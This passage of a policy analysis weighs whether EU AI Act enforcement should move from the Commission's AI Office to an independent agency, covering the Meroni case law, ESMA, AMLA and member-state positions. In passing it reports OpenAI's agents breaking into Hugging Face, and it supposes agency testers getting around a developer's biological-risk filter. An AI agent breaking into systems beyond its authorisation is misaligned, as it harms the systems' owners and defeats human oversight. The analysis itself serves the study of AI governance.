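| Parliament's AI Office, 2023 | Mainly coordination | National authorities control the board | Own budget | Own staff, no number | Seat without a vote | Dropped |
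| DSA agency on AMLA's model | Investigations and fines | Fixed terms, protected from dismissal | Existing platform fee | 200–250 | Designates platforms, sets broad principles | 3–4 years after the law |
| AI-only agency, 2024 version | Direct supervision of high-risk entities | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Digital agency on the ECB's model | Investigations and fines | Governments appoint, Parliament confirms | "Sufficient", source open | Not given | Loses direct enforcement | Not given |
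| Digital agency built from HaDEA | Investigations and fines | Council appoints from a Commission shortlist | EU budget and fees | 450–500 | Designates companies and models, drafts the shortlist | During the 2028–2034 budget |

### Separation inside the Commission

The Commission could act much sooner by reorganising itself. It created the AI Office by its own decision and could amend that decision within months. It could move the two enforcement units out of DG CONNECT, give them their own budget and have them report to a commissioner with no responsibility for promoting AI. It could also stop staff from moving directly between enforcing the AI Act and funding AI companies.

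This change would go further than the separate teams that CERRE recommended in 2025, because Virkkunen would no longer have to choose between hiring a safety engineer and hiring another official for GenAI4EU. But a future president could reverse it as quickly as the Commission made it, unless Parliament and the national governments wrote it into the AI Act.

The European Data Protection Supervisor works under a separation of this kind. It supervises the EU's own institutions and also provides the secretariat for the European Data Protection Board, of which it is a member alongside the national authorities. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, the secretariat must take instructions only from the board's chair, and its staff must have separate reporting lines from the supervisor's other staff. The supervisor therefore cannot tell the secretariat how to prepare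 a case for the board.

The example shows that a separate reporting line is practical and that EU law can require one. It is a fairly easy case, though, because both jobs serve data protection. The AI Office's two jobs can conflict, and the College of Commissioners would still oversee both.

The supervisor is also independent of the Commission, for a reason relevant to the AI Act. CERRE quotes a 2022 speech in which Didier Reynders, then the justice commissioner, said that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to enforce data protection. He said the Commission therefore could not have the powers in that field that it has under the DMA and DSA. Reynders was explaining a legal rule and did not admit to bias, but he did accept that the Commission lacks the kind of independence the EU requires of enforcers in a related field.

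The ECB limits how much its governing council can interfere in bank supervision. It also sets interest rates, and it keeps the staff for the two jobs apart. A supervisory board drafts decisions about banks. Each draft takes effect unless the governing council objects, with written reasons, by a deadline of at most ten working days.

A similar rule for AI fines would let the College block a draft but not delay it for months by taking no action. If von der Leyen wanted to postpone a fine on an American developer until after a trade summit, she would need the College to object on the record. The rule would work best if the objection were public. The College might still give a plausible legal reason for a political decision, but it would have to defend that reason to Parliament and the press.

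### Reasons for not acting

The easiest remedy would be to require the AI Office to explain why it has not opened a case. Under the Omnibus, it must already explain this privately to national authorities, except where general-purpose models are concerned. If the Office does act on an authority's request, it must report important steps, such as opening proceedings, and the final outcome (Council of the EU, 2026).

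Legislators considered a stronger rule in an early compromise text, which would have obliged the Office to open proceedings whenever it reasonably suspected a breach. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that Cyprus, which was chairing the talks among national governments, made this optional. The change was sensible because an office with 40 safety staff cannot investigate every suspicion. However, the Office could keep this discretion and still publish the reasons for its choices.

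A rule could require the Office to publish a short notice within four months of any serious incident at a frontier developer. After the summer of 2026, the Office would have had to explain why it was pursuing OpenAI and Anthropic and what it had decided about Google. It could leave out business secrets and details that would help a company obstruct an investigation. The danger is that officials would learn to cite "other priorities" every time. Dates are harder to misrepresent, so once a case is over, the Office should also publish when it sent a draft decision to the College.

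### Which complaints each remedy answers

The table shows how well each remedy would address the critics' three complaints, about promotion, trade pressure and concentrated power. The ratings are judgements about the remedies' designs, since nobody has tried any of these remedies on AI.

| Remedy | Promotion | Trade pressure | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory or coordinating agency (the early plans) | Little | Little | A little, through outside scrutiny |
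| Cooperation forum | Little | None | A little |
| AI-only agency that also serves technological sovereignty | Partly | Partly, depending on who appoints its leaders | Partly |
| Digital agency on the ECB's model | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Digital agency built from HaDEA | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Separate enforcement unit in the Commission | Partly | None | A little |
| Time limit for objections by the College | A little | Partly | Partly |
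| Published reasons and dates | A little | Partly | Partly |

Zenner and Koomen say that the agency they propose would completely overcome foreign pressure. That is too optimistic, because the Commission would keep its power to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model passes the computing threshold can argue that the model is not dangerous enough for the extra duties, and the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

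If Mistral made that argument in 2034 and the Commission accepted it for industrial reasons, the new agency would have no safety duties to enforce for that model. The American government could press for the same treatment of an American model in a trade deal. The Commission would presumably also keep writing the guidelines and approving the codes of practice that define what counts as enough testing by developers.

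Zenner and Koomen would keep designation in the Commission so that the agency handles only technical questions and politicians make the political choices. Bruegel proposes the same for platforms. This does little harm for platforms, because the main test is whether a service has 45 million users in the EU, and anyone can check the Commission's answer against the published figures. Deciding whether an AI model poses a systemic risk takes much more judgement, and the engineers best able to decide would be working for the agency.

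## What EU law allows an agency to decide

The EU could probably give an independent agency most of the Commission's powers over AI models without changing the treaties. It is less certain whether the agency could judge if a developer has done enough about its model's risks, or take the model off the market, and these are the powers that matter most when a model is dangerous. The doubt comes from the Meroni doctrine, a series of court rulings since 1958 that limit how much discretion EU institutions may give to outside bodies. The doctrine does not rule out a separate enforcement unit inside the Commission, which would not be an outside body.

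### The scrap-metal case

In the 1950s scrap iron was scarce in the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's forerunner, and imported scrap cost more than local scrap. The High Authority, which later became the Commission, made all companies that used scrap share the extra cost through a fund. Two private-law bodies in Brussels ran the fund and set the contribution rate. Two Italian steel companies called Meroni did not pay, and they sued after the High Authority ordered them to pay in October 1956.

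*The Court of Justice in the Archives Project* (Patrin, 2021) reconstructs the case from the court's files. The Meroni companies complained that nobody had properly explained how the Brussels bodies calculated the sum. The High Authority replied that it had not given full reasons because it had delegated the work. *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021) adds that the companies also objected that large Italian steelmakers dominated the bodies. The rate was sensitive because big companies were helping to decide what their smaller competitors paid.

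The Court of Justice annulled both payment orders in 1958. If the High Authority had set the rate itself, it would have had to give reasons and publish its data, so that companies could challenge the result in court. The Brussels bodies had no such duties, and the High Authority could not give them more freedom than it had itself.

The Court then went further than the companies had asked and ruled that an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if a court can check their use against objective criteria. The institution may not delegate a discretion so wide that the outside body makes economic policy, because that is "an actual transfer of responsibility". Applying a formula that the High Authority had fixed would have been executive work, but choosing the formula was closer to policy because it determined which steelmakers bore the cost of imports.

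The Court had two reasons for this limit, with different consequences for an AI agency. Advocate General Karl Roemer, the Court's adviser in the case, was mainly concerned that companies should keep their protection in court. An AI agency could easily meet his concern, since developers could appeal against its decisions. The judges added, on their own initiative, that the treaty's division of power among the institutions was itself a guarantee for companies. A right of appeal does not fully meet the judges' concern, because it does not change who made the policy.

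### Discretion within limits

The doctrine became awkward as the EU created more agencies with real power. A 2012 law let ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, restrict or ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). ESMA's measures could override those of national regulators. Britain, then a member state, asked the Court to strike the power down.

The Court ruled against Britain in January 2014. It found that ESMA's powers were precisely defined and open to judicial review, and so did not amount to a "very large measure of discretion" (WLR Daily's *United Kingdom v European Parliament and another* (2014)). ESMA could act only if a threat to markets or financial stability had cross-border effects and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other authorities first and review each measure at least every three months.

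The ruling clearly allows an agency some discretion, since deciding whether a threat to financial stability exists takes judgement. It is less clear how much further the ruling goes. Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014) points out that the Court had to stress how narrow ESMA's power was. Two of the chambers' barristers had represented Britain, so they had a reason to read the defeat narrowly, but the conditions in the law support their reading. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* criticises the judgment for being too brief and for not fully engaging with the advocate general's arguments.

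### When the Commission has to approve

The Court was stricter in a 2024 case about the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In 2017 the Board drew up a plan that wiped out the shareholders of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and sold the bank to Santander for one euro. The Commission approved the plan within hours. EU law gives the Commission 24 hours to endorse such a plan or object to its discretionary parts.

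In case C-551/22 P, the Court held that the Board's plan had no binding legal effect on its own. Mondaq's *No standing without direct legal effect* explains that people therefore cannot sue over the plan, whereas the Commission's endorsement of it is binding. The Court relied on Meroni, reasoning that choosing how to rescue a bank and who bears the losses involves wide discretion, so an institution has to take responsibility for the choice.

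The Single Resolution Board needs the Commission's approval to rescue a failing bank, but it can refuse a rescue alone. In December 2025 the Court ruled on the Board's 2018 decision not to rescue ABLV, a Latvian bank, which argued that the Board had no power to issue such a decision. MLex's *ABLV loses ECJ appeal over Single Resolution Board's no-resolution decision* (2025) reports that the judges rejected the appeal entirely. According to the Board, they confirmed that the power to refuse a rescue is compatible with Meroni and needs no endorsement from another institution.

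AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, goes further in another respect. Its 2024 founding law lets it choose which high-risk financial companies to supervise, give them binding orders and fine them. Bruegel treats this as confirmation that EU law allows a large delegation of power. The law is good evidence that lawmakers believed such a delegation was legal, but the Court has not ruled on it. The first company AMLA fines could still argue that the law breaches the EU treaties.

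### The AI Act's powers one by one

The Commission's powers over AI models come from the AI Act, so Parliament and national governments could transfer them to an agency by amending the Act. Competition enforcement is different because the treaty itself gives it to the Commission. The table sorts the main AI powers by how easily an agency could take them over. No court has considered these powers, so the ratings are judgements based on the case law.

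| Power | Delegation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting information | Easy | Limited purpose, and a court can check whether the request was necessary |
| Evaluating a model | Easy | Technical work that outside experts may already do |
| Designating a model as posing systemic risk | Easy above the computing threshold, otherwise arguable | The threshold is a number, but exceptions require judgement |
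| Setting a fine | Arguable, probably possible | ESMA already fines companies, but the AI Act gives less guidance on amounts |
| Judging whether risk measures suffice | Arguable for clear failures, hard for borderline cases | Few standards define an acceptable risk |
| Ordering a model restricted or withdrawn | Hard, unless the law sets narrow conditions | The enforcer must weigh safety against the cost to users |

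The case for delegating model evaluation is particularly strong. The AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. An agency would have to choose which models to evaluate, but every regulator has to set priorities, and an evaluation alone does not restrict what a developer may sell.

An agency that designated models could easily apply the computing threshold, but it would also have to judge developers' requests for exceptions. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as the model's abilities, training data and number of users. AMLA chooses whom to supervise, so an agency could probably designate these models too if the law specified how to weigh the criteria. It could not change the threshold, because the treaty lets lawmakers delegate that kind of amendment only to the Commission.

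Fines need similar guidance. The law on credit rating agencies, which ESMA enforces, lists the possible breaches, sets a range for each fine and specifies how much to add or subtract for aggravating or mitigating facts. The AI Act sets a maximum and requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so a fine on one of the largest companies could be anywhere from almost nothing to billions of euros. It helps that the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but a list like ESMA's would make an agency's legal position much safer.

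### How much judgement the AI Act requires

Bruegel considers the legal risk lower for the AI Act than for the Digital Markets Act, whose powers resemble the Commission's treaty powers over competition. It argues that the AI Act is mainly a product law, under which the enforcer checks compliance with set standards and has little discretion. For general-purpose models, it gives the example of the duty to keep information about training up to date.

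That duty is one of the simplest in the Act. Suppose instead that a model can help a novice with some of the steps in making a dangerous virus, and that the developer's filter blocks 99% of such requests. There is no EU standard for whether 99% is enough. Under the Code of Practice, developers propose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the enforcer must decide both whether to accept those criteria and whether the developer has met them. Bruegel makes a convincing argument for paperwork, but a much less convincing one for frontier safety. It acknowledges in the same brief that assessing measures against large-scale incidents from language models is complex and may involve some subjectivity.

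Existing product laws support both sides. In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the EU's aviation safety agency suspended flights of the aircraft in Europe a day before the American regulator grounded it. An EU agency can therefore take an important American product out of use within days. But the aviation agency had two crashes as evidence and detailed rules on what makes an aircraft safe. In medicine, the EU agency assesses drugs and makes recommendations, while the Commission formally grants or withdraws permission to sell them.

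Better standards would gradually make AI safety easier to delegate to an agency. If EU rules specified a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and a pass mark, enforcing them would be more like checking an aircraft's brakes. If the Commission set these rules through guidelines, the agency's decisions would be easier to defend in court, but the agency would be less independent of the Commission. Parliament and national governments could avoid this loss of independence by putting the main criteria into the Act, though they would then have to amend it as models changed.

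### Whether independence needs treaty change

Zenner and Koomen believe the EU could create their proposed agency now under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the usual basis for single-market laws. The Court of Justice accepted this basis for ESMA's power to restrict short selling, although its advocate general had disagreed. Leaving designation to the Commission would help the agency comply with the Meroni doctrine.

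That removes only part of the problem, because the agency Zenner and Koomen propose would still impose remedies and have to judge whether a developer's safety measures were good enough. They accept that combining strong powers with limited Commission oversight would create a constitutional tension that their design does not fully resolve. Their third step is therefore treaty change, which would also make the enforcers clearly accountable to Parliament.

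De Gregorio and Vicinanza are more cautious in *The Enforcement of European Digital Regulation*. They warn that, without treaty change, even binding opinions from a body set up to settle disputes between digital regulators could breach Meroni. They note that a data protection agency might have a stronger legal basis, because the treaties require an independent authority in that field. The treaties also provide for the ECB's independence and its role in supervising banks. An AI agency could copy the ECB's boards and terms of office, but an ordinary law could not give it the same constitutional status.

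An agency therefore seems able to investigate, test models and punish clear breaches without a treaty change, but it would probably need one to decide alone how much risk from AI Europe should accept.

### An order to withdraw a model

Suppose that in 2034 an agency finds that an American model can guide a novice through most of the steps in making a dangerous virus. The developer adds a filter, but the agency's testers get around it in a day. About 4,000 European companies use the model, and replacing it would cost them €300 million. The agency orders the developer to withdraw the model within 30 days, and the developer sues, arguing that an agency cannot lawfully take such a decision.

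On Bruegel's reading, a withdrawal order resembles the recall of an unsafe product. The Court would ask whether the agency had good evidence, followed the procedure and considered milder measures. It would probably uphold the order if the law contained limits like those on ESMA, for example by allowing withdrawal only after other measures had failed and requiring a review every three months.

On a stricter reading, the agency has made policy, because it weighed a small chance of a catastrophe against a certain cost of €300 million without a rule for how to do so. The Court could annul the order even if the model was as dangerous as the agency believed. To avoid this, lawmakers could copy the system for failing banks and require the Commission to endorse or reject the order within a few days.

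The order would then be legally safer, but the College of Commissioners could block it during a trade dispute. If the ABLV ruling also applied to AI, the agency could leave the model on the market without anyone's approval. Requiring political approval only for the strict decision would preserve much of the bias towards leniency that critics want to remove.

After a suitable treaty change, the agency could make the trade-off itself. The developer could still challenge the evidence or say that the order was disproportionate, but it could no longer argue that only an EU institution may make such a trade-off.

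Legal doubt would help the developer until the Court settled the question, which could take years. The Banco Popular ruling came seven years after the bank's rescue, and the ABLV ruling almost eight years after the Board's decision. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend an order, but the developer could ask the Court to suspend it and would have a serious argument.

Lawmakers could reduce the danger by letting the agency suspend a model for three months on its own authority and requiring the Commission's approval only for a permanent withdrawal. A short suspension would be much closer to the temporary bans that the Court accepted in 2014. The College could still let the model return, but only after the agency had published its findings.

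## The case for keeping enforcement in the Commission

Bruegel concluded in March 2026 that moving enforcement of the AI Act to an agency could do more harm than good, even if EU law let the agency do everything the Commission now does. Yet Bruegel thinks independence would improve digital enforcement, and it wants an agency for the Digital Services Act (DSA). Because it shares the critics' worries about political pressure, its doubts about moving AI Act enforcement are more persuasive than the Commission's defence of its own powers.

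### Bruegel's comparison of three laws

For each law, Bruegel weighed the likely gain from independent enforcement against the cost of separating enforcers from the rest of the Commission.

| | DSA | Digital Markets Act (DMA) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political pressure | Greatest, because of free speech | Less than for the DSA | Less than for the DSA |
| Main cost of an agency | Small, since the law is fairly settled | Loss of close work with the competition department | Loss of expertise while the law is still changing |
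| Legal risk under the Meroni doctrine | Manageable, as guidance narrows the enforcer's discretion | Highest | Lower |
| Verdict | Create an agency | Not now | Not now, perhaps later |

The DMA grew out of the Commission's competition cases, and officials still use it alongside competition law. For example, the largest platforms must tell the Commission when they intend to buy another company, which helps it decide whether to examine the merger. A separate DMA agency would make this cooperation harder. It might also pursue a company for conduct that the competition department was already investigating, and EU law forbids punishing a company twice for the same offence.

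The DSA attracts the most pressure because it deals with what people may say online. In July 2025, staff of the US House Judiciary Committee called the law a "foreign censorship threat" in a report. In January 2026, Polish president Karol Nawrocki vetoed a bill to implement the DSA in Poland, also over censorship. Bruegel therefore expects independence to help most with DSA enforcement. It also expects an agency to have less to decide, because the Commission keeps adding detail to the law through guidelines on subjects such as elections and the protection of children.

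The contrast with the AI Act is less sharp than the table suggests. The Act's duties for frontier developers are also broad, and the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines add detail in much the same way. The Act may also be coming under similar political pressure. Bruegel wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the Commission reportedly began preparing cases against two American developers. If those cases lead to large fines, the AI Act could become as contentious in Washington as the DSA. Bruegel's verdict on the AI Act would then depend almost entirely on its arguments about expertise and the changing law.

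### Scarce experts

Bruegel's main concern is the drafting of future AI laws. It expects the Commission's AI proposals to become significantly worse if experts leave the AI Office, which helps draft them.

The AI Office has so few experts that dividing them between two bodies would be difficult. Suppose three of the roughly 40 people in the safety unit know how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A separate agency would need all three to investigate developers. But under most proposals, the Commission would still write guidelines and decide which models pose systemic risk, so it would need at least one of them. If the three were split, an illness or a job offer from a developer could leave one of the bodies with nobody who understood the subject.

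There are ways to reduce this loss. The EU's aviation safety agency drafts technical rules that the Commission then adopts, and ESMA does the same in finance. An AI agency could have a similar right to draft guidelines and codes. Zenner and Koomen would have their agency publish yearly assessments of new technological risks for lawmakers to use, and would leave policy and designation officials in the Commission. None of these measures fully replaces having a model tester take part when the Commission decides whether to change the Act itself.

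Moving enforcement to an agency would do little to narrow the gap between EU salaries and those at companies such as OpenAI, because EU agencies follow the same general pay rules as the Commission. An agency might still attract more experts. Bruegel cites research suggesting that independent regulators are more likely than governments to employ people with the necessary technical skills.

Novelli and colleagues compared three designs in 2024: enforcement inside the Commission, an agency, and a mixture in which a Commission department works closely with one or more agencies. They judged the mixture most likely to keep working as AI changes. They also noted that most EU agencies keep strong ties to their parent department in the Commission. This weakens both sides' arguments, because if an AI agency stayed close to DG CONNECT, the Commission would lose less expertise but the agency would gain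 less independence.

### Shared premises and poor coordination

The expertise argument depends on people in the same institution working together. Zenner and Koomen reply that they often don't. They write that Commission insiders praise the benefits of keeping everything in one institution, but that the AI Office and the DSA and DMA teams have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes.

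The Grok incident shows why coordination matters. In January 2026, sexualised fake images of women and children made with the image generator Grok flooded the social network X. Bruegel notes that the yearly DSA risk assessment X had given the Commission five months earlier did not mention this danger. Professional model testers might have spotted the omission. It is unclear whether the DSA team asked them, and the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's model rules.

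ChatGPT now falls under both laws, and the problem seems to persist. According to Uuk's summary, an autumn 2026 analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the DSA team and the AI Office, both part of DG CONNECT, connect their risk assessments and develop a shared method of rating risks.

This is a good reply to the claim that the Commission already gets the full benefit of shared expertise, but a weaker argument for an agency, because separate organisations usually find it harder to share confidential files. Zenner and Koomen would avoid that by having one agency enforce all three laws and organising its staff by type of problem, such as online safety or AI models, instead of by law. DG CONNECT could reorganise its teams this way without waiting for an agency.

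### A law that is still changing

Bruegel concludes that lawmakers struggle to anticipate where AI is going, and that it would be unwise to build an agency around rules that may not last. It cites the late addition of the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed before the Act had fully taken effect.

Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant parts of the Act will have been in force for two years by the time their agency takes shape, during the EU budget period that starts in 2028. But rules already in force may still need replacing. In 2024, Novelli and colleagues already thought the computing threshold for systemic risk was quickly becoming outdated, because smaller models were becoming more capable.

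Even so, the Omnibus is weaker evidence of instability than Bruegel suggests, because it did not change the main duties on model providers, which an agency would enforce. The agency's basic work of demanding documents, testing models and investigating incidents would also stay the same under most amendments. Lawmakers substantially revised the rules for credit rating agencies in 2013, soon after ESMA began supervising them, without having to redesign ESMA.

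If the EU had to wait for a stable law before creating an agency, the Commission could delay the agency indefinitely by proposing more changes. It could do this even unintentionally, since developments in AI will probably keep creating good reasons to revise the law.

### The years before an agency is ready

Bruegel estimates that setting up an AI agency would take three to four years, but that period would start only once the law had changed. If the whole process took as long as it did for the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), it would take more than six years. AI could change a lot in that time. Seven years before the Commission's enforcement powers began, the best-known language model was GPT-2, which could barely keep a story consistent for a page. If AI becomes dangerous soon, the Commission will have to deal with it, even if the EU decides to create an agency.

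Enforcement could also slow down while the EU built the agency. Managers would spend time on offices and recruitment, and engineers might not want to join a unit that was about to move. Experts from the Commission's research centre moved to Finland to join the European Chemicals Agency, and some AI engineers would probably resign if a similar move meant leaving Brussels. The Commission would have little reason to enlarge a unit it was going to lose.

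A careful transition could avoid most of this. The Commission could keep its powers until the agency was ready and finish the cases it had already opened. At the pace of the first DSA case, a proceeding opened against OpenAI in January 2027 would end in about January 2029, long before an agency could take over. National authorities continued to supervise banks while AMLA was preparing to start work. The timing argument is therefore a strong reason to give the AI Office more staff now. It does little to justify putting off work on an agency, because the longer an agency would take to set up, the earlier the EU would have to start if it wanted one.

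### Accountability to Parliament and the courts

Regulators make policy choices even when they only apply the law. The AI Office may have to choose, for example, between investigating cyberattacks and investigating biological risks. Defenders of Commission enforcement can argue that people who answer to elected politicians should make such choices. CERRE supports an EU digital agency but accepts part of this argument. It warns against letting an agency end up making high-level trade-offs between policy goals, because it thinks politicians should make them.

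The European Parliament can question the commissioners, set up inquiries or dismiss all the commissioners together. In November 2025 the Socialists and Democrats, Parliament's second-largest group, reportedly requested a formal inquiry into whether the Commission had failed to enforce the DSA. The leaders of a separate agency would also have to attend hearings, but Parliament usually could not remove them over a decision it disliked.

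CERRE points out that this accountability to Parliament is also part of the problem. The treaties make the Commission independent of national governments but not of Parliament, and lawyers have doubted for decades whether such a body can judge competition cases impartially. A majority of MEPs that wanted cheaper AI for European companies could press Virkkunen to be lenient with developers, and a different majority could press her to be strict. Parliament is better placed to ask why the Commission opens so few cases than to decide the outcome of individual cases.

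Companies can already challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, and they could challenge an agency's decisions there too, so judicial review is not a reason to prefer either enforcer.

### Political weight

The Commission has more than 30,000 staff and decades of experience in enforcing rules against very large companies. In September 2024 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's order that Ireland recover €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, and its €2.4 billion fine on Google. A company that loses a dispute with the Commission also has to deal with it on mergers, data rules and public contracts. Defenders of Commission enforcement can reasonably doubt that a new agency of a few hundred people would deter Google as much.

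But the Commission's size did not make it quick. Zenner and Koomen note that the Google case took more than seven years from the fine to the final ruling, and Google's conduct continued throughout. They credit independent courts for the victories.

A small regulator can also make a large AI developer change its product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, which is independent and much smaller than the Commission, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. The authority's influence came from its legal power over a market that OpenAI wanted to serve, and an EU agency would have power over a much larger market.

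The Commission's influence is most useful against governments. It negotiates trade deals, and a 2023 EU law lets it retaliate against economic coercion. An agency could do neither. But the Commission also has more interests that governments can threaten. In July 2021 it suspended work on an EU digital levy under American pressure. In 2024 it dropped a requirement that would have protected some cloud services from foreign courts, after the United States threatened to exclude European companies from its public contracts. In November 2025 American officials openly asked for digital concessions in return for lower steel tariffs. They could make that offer because the Commission handles both subjects. If an agency enforced the AI Act, the Commission could still defend the agency's decisions in trade talks, but it could not offer to change them.

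### Agencies can be captured too

Legally independent authorities do not always act independently. EU law requires national data protection authorities to be independent, but they enforce the same privacy law very differently. In 2024 Germany's authorities issued 416 fines, Spain's 281 and Italy's 140, while a dozen countries issued fewer than ten each. Some of this variation reflects the size of the countries.

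Ireland's authority is the most important example, because it is the lead regulator for most large American platforms. Zenner and Koomen cite a calculation by Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner and longtime opponent of the authority, that it dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. They add that it has never completed an inquiry into Google and that Ireland has appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of the authority's commissioners. Ireland depends on American technology companies for jobs and tax, so its regulator, though formally independent, may face some of the pressure that critics see in the Commission.

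An EU agency could face the same pressure to attract AI investment if national regulators sat on its board, because their governments also want that investment. In November 2025, Portugal sent other governments a note on how it might pay for a digital regulator with wider tasks (Council of the EU, *Funding model of the national regulatory authority considering expanded digital responsibilities*, 2025). It wanted to make sure that regulation of data centres and AI gigafactories did not discourage foreign investors.

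A board can also correct a lenient member, because the majority may not share one country's interest in a company. Ireland's data protection authority planned not to fine Meta, but the board of national data protection authorities overruled it, and the Irish authority fined the company €1.2 billion in 2023.

Political appointments are another danger. Two of Zenner and Koomen's examples involve the Commission itself: the sudden promotion of Martin Selmayr, the president's chief of staff, to its top civil service post in 2018, and an alleged attempt to install one of its own officials as European Data Protection Supervisor. These examples suggest that an agency would be less independent than its designers hope if the Commission drew up the shortlist for its leaders, but they are poor evidence that enforcement is safer in the Commission.

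### Safety rules and trust

The Commission answers critics by arguing that promotion and regulation serve the same end. At Stanford University in 2025, Virkkunen rejected the idea that regulation kills innovation, saying that regulation "creates the legal certainty that innovators and investors need to take risks", according to Stanford HAI's *Europe's Innovation Pivot* (2025). In Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), she described success as stronger European technology industries whose products businesses use and people can trust.

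Virkkunen's claim about legal certainty is plausible. Susan Athey, an economist who spoke at the same event, said investors stay away if they can't tell whether a product will count as high-risk. But certainty comes from clear and stable rules, and the AI Omnibus changed the high-risk rules at the last moment.

There is less evidence for the claim about trust. ChatGPT gained about 100 million users within two months of its release, long before the EU had an AI law, so consumers do not wait for safety rules. Hospitals and banks may be more cautious, because a mistake could harm patients or customers and lead to lawsuits. A good test would compare the use of AI in similar countries with and without such rules, but the EU's rules are too new for that comparison.

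Even if safety rules create trust, some of them block or delay products first. Italy's order deprived its residents of ChatGPT for four weeks. Suppose that withdrawing a dangerous model in 2027 would cost European companies €100 million that year, but would increase trust enough to bring €20 million of extra benefits from AI in each of the next ten years. The withdrawal would be worthwhile even without counting the harm it prevented. But by the time this Commission's term ends in 2029, all of the cost and only about €40 million of the benefit would have occurred.

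A regulator that wants people to trust AI may also prefer to fix problems quietly, because disclosing a serious flaw makes a technology look less safe for a while, even if it leads to improvements. American officials' early assurances that ValuJet was safe may be an example. An enforcer that cared only about safety would have less reason to protect the industry's image.

The trust argument also does little to show who should enforce the rules. If people use AI more when they believe someone is checking it, an agency with no stake in the industry might reassure them more than the Commission. Virkkunen said at Stanford that the EU would apply the AI Act "in a very innovation-friendly manner". She meant simpler rules and help for small companies, which are reasonable aims, but her remark is unlikely to reassure people who worry that the Commission will be too lenient.

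### What member states want

National governments are less interested in an AI agency than Bruegel's account implies. Bruegel's source for the October 2025 discussion of a single EU digital regulator is *EU single digital regulator on agenda at meeting of 13 European ministers* (Bertuzzi, 2025), which was written three weeks before the meeting and based on a draft agenda from Portugal.

The 13 countries belong to the D9+, an informal group of digitally advanced member states that includes Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Ireland but not Germany, France or Italy. The group's *Lisbon Declaration* (2025), which the ministers adopted at the meeting, calls for simpler rules and better coordination among regulators but does not mention the idea of a single EU regulator. Chronicle.lu (2025), reporting Luxembourg's account of the meeting, says some participants praised the idea of a single national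 digital regulator.

Portugal's later note supports this version. A Council of the EU (2025) agenda lists it as "financing for the Single Digital regulator", but the note concerns Portugal's own authority. The ministers therefore probably spent more time on one digital regulator in each country than on taking powers from the Commission. The group met again in June 2026 and agreed on D9+'s *Luxembourg Declaration* (2026), which prioritises evaluating how efficiently the EU governs digital matters. That evaluation could eventually lead to an agency, but the ministers did not propose one.

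Larger countries have mostly tried to protect their own regulators. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* that Italy, Germany and others wanted to limit the new powers that the AI Omnibus would give the AI Office. Zenner and Koomen add that Ireland and Germany have also resisted standalone EU regulators, Ireland because it hosts most of the American platforms and Germany because it wants to protect federal and state powers. According to Zenner and Koomen, smaller countries admit that they cannot enforce so many digital laws alone.

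French President Emmanuel Macron complained in November 2025 that the Commission was reluctant to confront American platforms. But in the Omnibus negotiations, only France explicitly supported ending the registration of AI systems that providers consider low-risk, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI*. The same report describes all 27 governments as wanting to control how quickly the AI rules take effect, to limit the impact on European companies. An agency whose leaders these governments appointed would be free of the Commission's industrial policy, but the governments' own industrial policies could still influence it.

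### What companies want

Companies have campaigned much more over what the AI Act requires than over who enforces it. Some also make the Commission's argument about trust. Nanna-Louise Linde, who runs Microsoft's European government affairs, said that people "will only use technology that they trust", according to IO+'s *Regulate to compete*. She was talking about cybersecurity, and Microsoft sells security products, so her remark is weak evidence that the company would welcome a strict AI enforcer.

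Zenner and Koomen expect some technology companies to oppose an agency because they benefit from divided and hesitant enforcement. They also think large companies may come to prefer an agency, since its decisions would be more predictable than those of a Commission under pressure from several governments. A frontier developer might accept the occasional fine in return for knowing which tests it had to run. But a company that expects Washington to protect it has a reason to want the Commission to keep enforcement, because American tariff threats are more likely to work on it.
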